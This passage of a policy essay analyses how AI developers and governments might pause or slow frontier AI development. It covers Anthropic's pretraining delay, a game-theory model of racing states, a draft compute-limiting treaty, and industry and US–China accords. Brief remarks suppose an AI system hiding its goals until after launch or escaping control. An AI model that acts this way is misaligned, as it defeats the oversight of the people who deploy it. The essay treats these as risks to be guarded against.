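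It did so again in November, this time without an incident. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Anthropic decided that its next generation of models needed better alignment and security than it could yet provide. It moved the start of pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, from November to January, while smaller-scale research continued. Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d'IA* reports that Dario Amodei will extend the six-week delay if he isn't satisfied with progress by January. He announced the delay 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading, when investors had an interest in the next model arriving on time.

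A six-week delay barely reduces the risk by itself. If the launch risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year, six weeks brings it down to 19.8%. But Anthropic also moved dozens of employees to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. If that doubled the rate of safety progress for a year, the risk would fall to about 16% instead of 18%. The delay is worth more if those people stay in their new jobs after training starts.

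Anthropic also adopted one rule that outsiders could check. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones. The rule doesn't depend on what rivals do, but a two-week wait isn't evidence that a model is aligned, so the rule's value depends on what Anthropic tests in that time and whether a bad result would extend the wait. Further rules may follow, since EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development.

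In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. That would be an absolute threshold, but he doesn't say what evidence would persuade him. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks Anthropic can build AI safely or how it would find out if it couldn't.

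During the year, these companies gave up time and revenue when their written rules didn't clearly require it, which counts against the most cynical view of them. But a company that waits for an incident before pausing would not be prompted to pause by a system that hid its goals until after launch. The companies' decisions were also hard for outsiders to predict. A competitor that had studied OpenAI's policy in August couldn't have known that OpenAI would stop most of its advanced work in September, and would have had little reason to slow down in the meantime.

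## Getting developers to wait together

A developer that expects a careless rival to launch first can have good reason to launch a system it would otherwise keep working on. It loses that reason if the rival waits too. In the earlier example, the rival was 80% likely to launch first and its system had a 50% chance of a good outcome, so the developer needed only 59% confidence in its own system to launch. If an agreement lowered the chance of the rival launching first to 5%, the developer would need 93% confidence, close to what it would need with no rivals.

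Signing an agreement to wait won't by itself make a failed launch less likely. Each developer has to believe that a failed launch would hurt it badly, or it will be tempted to sign and carry on in secret. Developers also need a way to check that the others have stopped, and need to know what will happen to anyone who starts again.

### Two states that can race or pause

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple game to work out when two rival states would each pause work on superintelligence out of self-interest. The paper is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed. Two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which wants a ban on superintelligence, but anyone can check the formulas.

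A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its system, which is a disaster for both states. A state that pauses avoids this risk but is less likely to beat a rival that races. The 15% is a judgement based on surveys of researchers. The median estimate for extinction in these surveys is often about 5%, but more than a third of researchers see at least a 10% chance of some comparable disaster.

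The game has four variables:

- the capability gap (Δ), or how far ahead the leading state is
- the winner's advantage (W), which runs from 0 if losing to a safe rival is as good as winning, to 1 if the loser gets nothing
- the cost of losing control (C), measured against a safe win, which is worth 1
- technological uncertainty (σ), which makes the result of the race harder to predict

If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). Racing against a state that has paused multiplies a state's odds of winning by e^(0.15/σ). With σ at 0.1, one of two equal states can raise its chance from 50% to 82% by racing alone. A state's expected payoff is

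P(win) × (s − (1 − s)C) + P(lose) × (s′(1 − W) − (1 − s′)C)

Here s is the chance that its own system would stay under control, which is 1 if it pauses and 0.85 if it races, and s′ is the same chance for its rival. For two equal states and W = 1, the payoffs to one of them are:

| Cost of losing control (C) | Both pause | It races alone | It pauses alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
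| 5 | 0.50 | 0.08 | −0.43 | −0.33 |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 |

At a cost of 1, each state does better by racing whatever its rival does, so both race and get 0.28 each, when they could have had 0.50 each if both had paused. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Once the cost passes about 1.6, each state does best by copying the other. Once it passes about 8.9, a state should pause even if its rival races.

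Roussel and colleagues name four situations. In "Preemption", the only stable outcome is that both states race. In "Trust", both would happily pause together, but each will race if it expects the other to. In "Safe Harmony" both pause, and in "Subversion" the leader pauses while the laggard races. Their formulas give these ranges for C, with W at 1 and σ at 0.1:

| Leader's chance of winning if both make the same choice | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
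|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | never | above 8.9 |
| 73% | below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | never | above 4.3 |
| 88% | below 1.4 | never | 1.4 to 3.6 | above 3.6 |

A leader with an 88% chance of winning can justify pausing even when the harm from a catastrophe is set fairly low. The laggard can then raise its chance of winning from 12% to 38% by racing, which leaves a 6% risk of catastrophe, compared with 15% if both raced. A smaller lead makes a joint pause harder to start. A laggard with a 27% chance of winning gives up less by gambling than an equal rival would, so the harm has to reach 2.8 before it will join.

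A joint pause becomes more likely as leaders grow more afraid of losing control. Making it less painful to lose the race also helps. If the loser of a safe race kept 30% of the prize, two equal states would be willing to pause together when the harm from losing control was 0.8, instead of 1.6. An agreement to share the benefits of superintelligence could therefore make it easier to agree to wait for it.

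Doubling σ lowers the two changes for equal states to 0.8 and 2.2. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, but one state always wins in their formulas, so σ measures how much luck affects who wins. More luck makes the race safer here, much as it did in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model.

### Whether racing is always the best reply

Many critics of a moratorium think a state should race whatever the other side does. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank cited by Roussel and colleagues, warned that an American pause would "hand an enormous advantage to China". It pointed to the head of Alibaba, who had announced a plan for superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. Katzke and Futerman argue nearly the opposite in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025). As Roussel and colleagues summarise it, a race maximises the risk of both war and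 loss of control, so restraint is the only sound strategy and the difficulty is establishing trust.

Either side could be right, depending on C. For equal states, racing is always the best reply when C is below 1.6, and when C is between 1.6 and 8.9 the problem is one of trust. With W at 1, a C of 1.6 means that the drop from defeat to catastrophe is 1.6 times as large as the drop from victory to defeat. Most people would put C far higher if the catastrophe were extinction. A leader who considers defeat by a rival almost as bad as extinction would put C below 1.6, and would race.

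The critics' evidence also concerns a pause by one side. A Chinese company's investment plan doesn't show that China would refuse a pause binding both countries. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, which shares an author with the preprint, argues that China doesn't yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

In the game, a state that pauses removes the whole risk and loses nothing by waiting, which may make pausing look better than it is. If a pause still left a 5% risk, two equal states would pause together only if the cost were above about 2. The race in the game also ends when one state wins, and each state behaves like one person, although a president may care more about the next election. Roussel and colleagues expect that more competitors would make a joint pause harder.

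They think governments' estimate of the cost is rising, and they cite opinion polls, the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in 2023, and the safety institutes that followed. But founding an institute is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a race, so this is weak evidence that any government's estimate is high enough to make it pause.

### How good the checks must be

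Under the same payoffs, with two equal states and a cost of 2, a state should pause only if it is at least 79% sure that the other will. With a cost of 5, 20% is enough. Inspectors therefore need to provide much less assurance when both governments fear a high cost.

At a cost of 1, a state can gain by racing in secret, so reassurance isn't enough. The state gets 0.57 if the other never notices and 0.28 if the other notices and races too, compared with 0.50 if both wait honestly. Cheating is worse than waiting, on average, once the chance of discovery is above about 24%. That figure is low because it assumes that the other state can catch up completely, when a state that learns of the cheating a year late may already have lost.

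*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles. An inspector can't tell how capable a model is by looking at a building. The most detailed proposal for an agreement therefore relies on counting chips.

### A draft treaty

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a treaty led by the United States and China. They work at MIRI and don't think developers are on course to solve alignment in time. They estimate that an American pause would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. If only those two countries paused, the next competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years. So the coalition would have to recruit nearly every country and restrain the rest.

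The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. Training DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so nobody could train another model on that scale, though people could go on using existing ones.

Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in total in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips through sales records, power consumption and whistleblowers. Inspectors would at first have constant physical access to the chips, but might later rely on tamper-resistant devices built into them.

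Limits on computing would soon stop working if researchers kept finding better training methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take fewer than 10²² in a little over four years, and a developer could train it without approval. The treaty would therefore also ban research that advances towards superintelligence or weakens the checks. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, so governments could monitor it through interviews, informants and intelligence work.

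This ban would probably target a theorist with an unpublished AGI design, and even discussing the design with a few colleagues could count as forbidden research. Scher and colleagues cite American legal restrictions on publishing nuclear research as a precedent for government controls. The ban would start with machine learning and could extend to other approaches if they seemed likely to work. But if Byrnes is right that a gaming computer would be enough for AGI, counting chips wouldn't stop anyone who knew the method. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would fail if a method that needs far less computing succeeded.

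Countries that refused to join would face export controls and sanctions. If those failed, members could take unspecified further steps to disrupt a project. The halt could last for decades, until alignment researchers had years of success and agreed that their methods would work on superintelligence. Scher and colleagues call a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable but, like the Statement on Superintelligence, don't say what chance would be acceptable. They admit that no government was ready to sign, and they suggest starting with confidence-building and transparency measures.

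### What companies have offered

Amodei (2026) asks for much less in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, two months after an employees' letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. He wants companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up, but he doesn't ask them to stop.

The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out Dario Amodei's plan. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees, so they could check whether it followed its own safety rules. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits to the rate of progress. Finally, their governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Amodei says some agreements between companies would be legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law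 restricts deals between rivals to hold back a product.

He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. How much it falls depends on how well companies use the time. If a 20% launch risk falls by a tenth each year, it will be about 16% after two years. To halve in that time, it would have to fall by about 29% a year.

Sam Altman agreed that frontier AI development needed pacing and promised to let evaluators into OpenAI too. Elon Musk replied "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither man endorsed the whole plan, and Musk named no policy. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also expressed support. But Alberto reports that Donald Trump refused a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and that Xi Jinping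 called the idea a "Cold War playbook".

Amodei gave Beijing some reason to be suspicious. He wants China's help in the last step, but he also wants to keep advanced chips from China and insists that a slowdown must not let it overtake the United States. A government that expects to stay behind under an agreement has little reason to join. In the game, the harm from racing must be greater to make a laggard pause than to make an equal rival pause.

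Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should police itself at all. He thinks Anthropic is winning the race and notes that it was preparing to go public, so it could gain from rules that kept its competitors behind. He prefers regulation that changes what companies can profit from. By November, Amodei was proposing principles for legislation as well. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei presents five elements as the minimum for an effective law.

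### What governments have agreed

Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now includes xAI) signed the White House accord on 29 September. It covers internal controls, a team to run them, an outside auditor and a board committee to supervise. It is voluntary, though the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) observes that such promises can influence what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that didn't sign.

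In early December the companies met officials and agreed to some deadlines, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By 31 December they are to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a process for monitoring alignment. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for internal controls, and they aim to hold the first committee meeting. None of this requires a company to delay a launch. The government task force that oversees AI policy exists partly to keep America in the lead, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*, so it is unlikely to press companies to wait.

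The United States and China also agreed in September to begin a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing models before release. They had already agreed on a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

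Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said both leaders agreed that a human must always be involved in major military action (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). China's official news agency said Xi wanted the two countries to ensure that AI "remains under human control" (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). The leaders announced no major breakthrough (The Straits Times, *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*) and were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

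These talks could help with the first requirement, a shared view of the danger. A warning about an escaped system would be much more persuasive coming from the country that built it. But the promise about military decisions wouldn't stop a company from launching a misaligned AGI for civilian use.

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Bessent said China was ordering few of the chips it could still buy because it was developing its own. A Chinese chip supply could make a later treaty harder to verify, since Scher and colleagues rely on there being few chip suppliers for inspectors to watch.

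| Proposal | What it asks for | Who has to join | How others could check | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty | A halt to large training runs and related research | The US and China first, then nearly everyone | Chip inspections, interviews, intelligence | A proposal by researchers |
| Amodei's plan | Slower progress | Leading companies, later governments | Evaluators inside each company | Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit evaluators |
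| White House accord | Internal controls and audits | Six American companies | Auditors that the companies hire | First deadlines at the end of December |
| US–China dialogue | Shared testing methods and warnings of incidents | Two governments | No announced method | Talks continuing, with no limits on development |

### Objections to waiting together

The most common objection is that somebody will cheat. Inspectors would certainly miss some chips, but the agreement only has to be safer than the race it replaces. Suppose a secret project has a 20% chance of succeeding despite the checks and would then cause a catastrophe half the time, and that the risk of catastrophe is otherwise 5%. The total risk is 14%, compared with 40% in the earlier example of two developers who each raced with a 60% chance of success.

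The greater danger may be that a country openly breaks the agreement. If it had kept its chips, it could throw out the inspectors and start training at once. Scher and colleagues note that if every country had dismantled its chips and chip factories, rebuilding might take a decade or more, which would leave time to respond. They chose to let countries keep chips under inspection so that people could go on using today's AI.

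A treaty like this would also give governments new powers to watch researchers and control computing. Scher and colleagues reply that without it, one to ten people at a private company might control a superintelligence. That is a good answer if the alternative is one company winning, but it is less reassuring about a council run by two governments, which could exempt their own projects or use the inspections against critics. Narrow legal powers and inspectors from several countries would reduce this danger, though each government would be tempted to weaken these safeguards.

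If AGI would cure diseases, more people will die while developers wait. Amodei writes that his father died of an illness that became curable a few years later, and he still wants to slow down. The treaty would permit specialised AI, which might produce some of the same medicines, but the long lives in Bostrom's calculation depend on superintelligence. On his assumptions, people alive today should want a builder with a 50% launch risk to wait about nine years. The deaths are therefore a weak objection to a pause of a year or two, but a strong one to a halt of several decades unless future generations count heavily.

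A pause could even leave the risk higher than it was at the start. Suppose that the launch risk is 50%, that the agreement collapses after ten years, and that the rush afterwards adds ten percentage points. The final risk is about 27% if safety research has reduced the risk by 10% a year in the meantime, but 55% if the ban has slowed that reduction to 1% a year. An agreement should therefore fund safety research as well as forbid other work, and let researchers study the strongest existing models. Scher and colleagues add that postponing the pause also has a downside, because chips spread and governments may build secret facilities.

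### Before there is an agreement

A company that can't safely stop alone can promise to stop if others do. This commitment would work in the opposite direction from most clauses about rivals in companies' policies, which let a company relax its precautions when a competitor is careless. It would name the other developers, the capability or level of risk at which everyone stops, the evidence each must show, and how soon the others may resume if one breaks its promise.

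A company that promises to pause if others do gives up little while its rivals refuse, and the public can see who is refusing. The promise should take effect once enough companies have made it, because if each waits for another to stop first, nobody stops. Requiring every company in the world to join would give the most reluctant one a veto, so it might be enough to include the developers within about a year of the leader. A leader with a long head start has less need to make its pause depend on others, since in the game-theory model it can gain by pausing alone.

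Outside evaluators make these promises easier to believe. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 50% chance that a company has really paused. If an evaluator who would detect four out of five secret training runs reports finding none, the rival's estimate should rise to 83%, just above the 79% that an equal rival needs before it will wait at a cost of 2. The report is worth much less if the company chose the evaluator, pays the bill and can edit the findings, so a company should give up as much of that control as it can. It can start doing this without waiting for its competitors.

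A single researcher also has some influence, especially if several companies want to hire them. Amodei asks recruits who joined Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few have done this, those companies nearly always take more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz likes this method but objects to Anthropic's larger strategy of setting an example while racing towards superintelligence, because the racing encourages others to race. He says Anthropic could set the same example from second place.

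Anyone with evidence that AGI is close, or that it would need much less computing than people assume, should consider telling a government. Officials who believe that only a few enormous data centres matter will write rules that don't cover a design that can run on less. But telling a government can also start a secret project, as it did in Germany in 1939. In 2024 an American commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI, so a theorist can't assume officials will respond cautiously.

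The theorist should therefore begin by telling officials roughly how much computing the design would take, how easily others might find it, and what could go wrong, because they need this information to make rules. A government institute that tests AI for safety is a better first contact than a ministry that wants to win the race. If officials need to know whether the claim is credible, the technical reader who has already examined the design can vouch for it without revealing the method.
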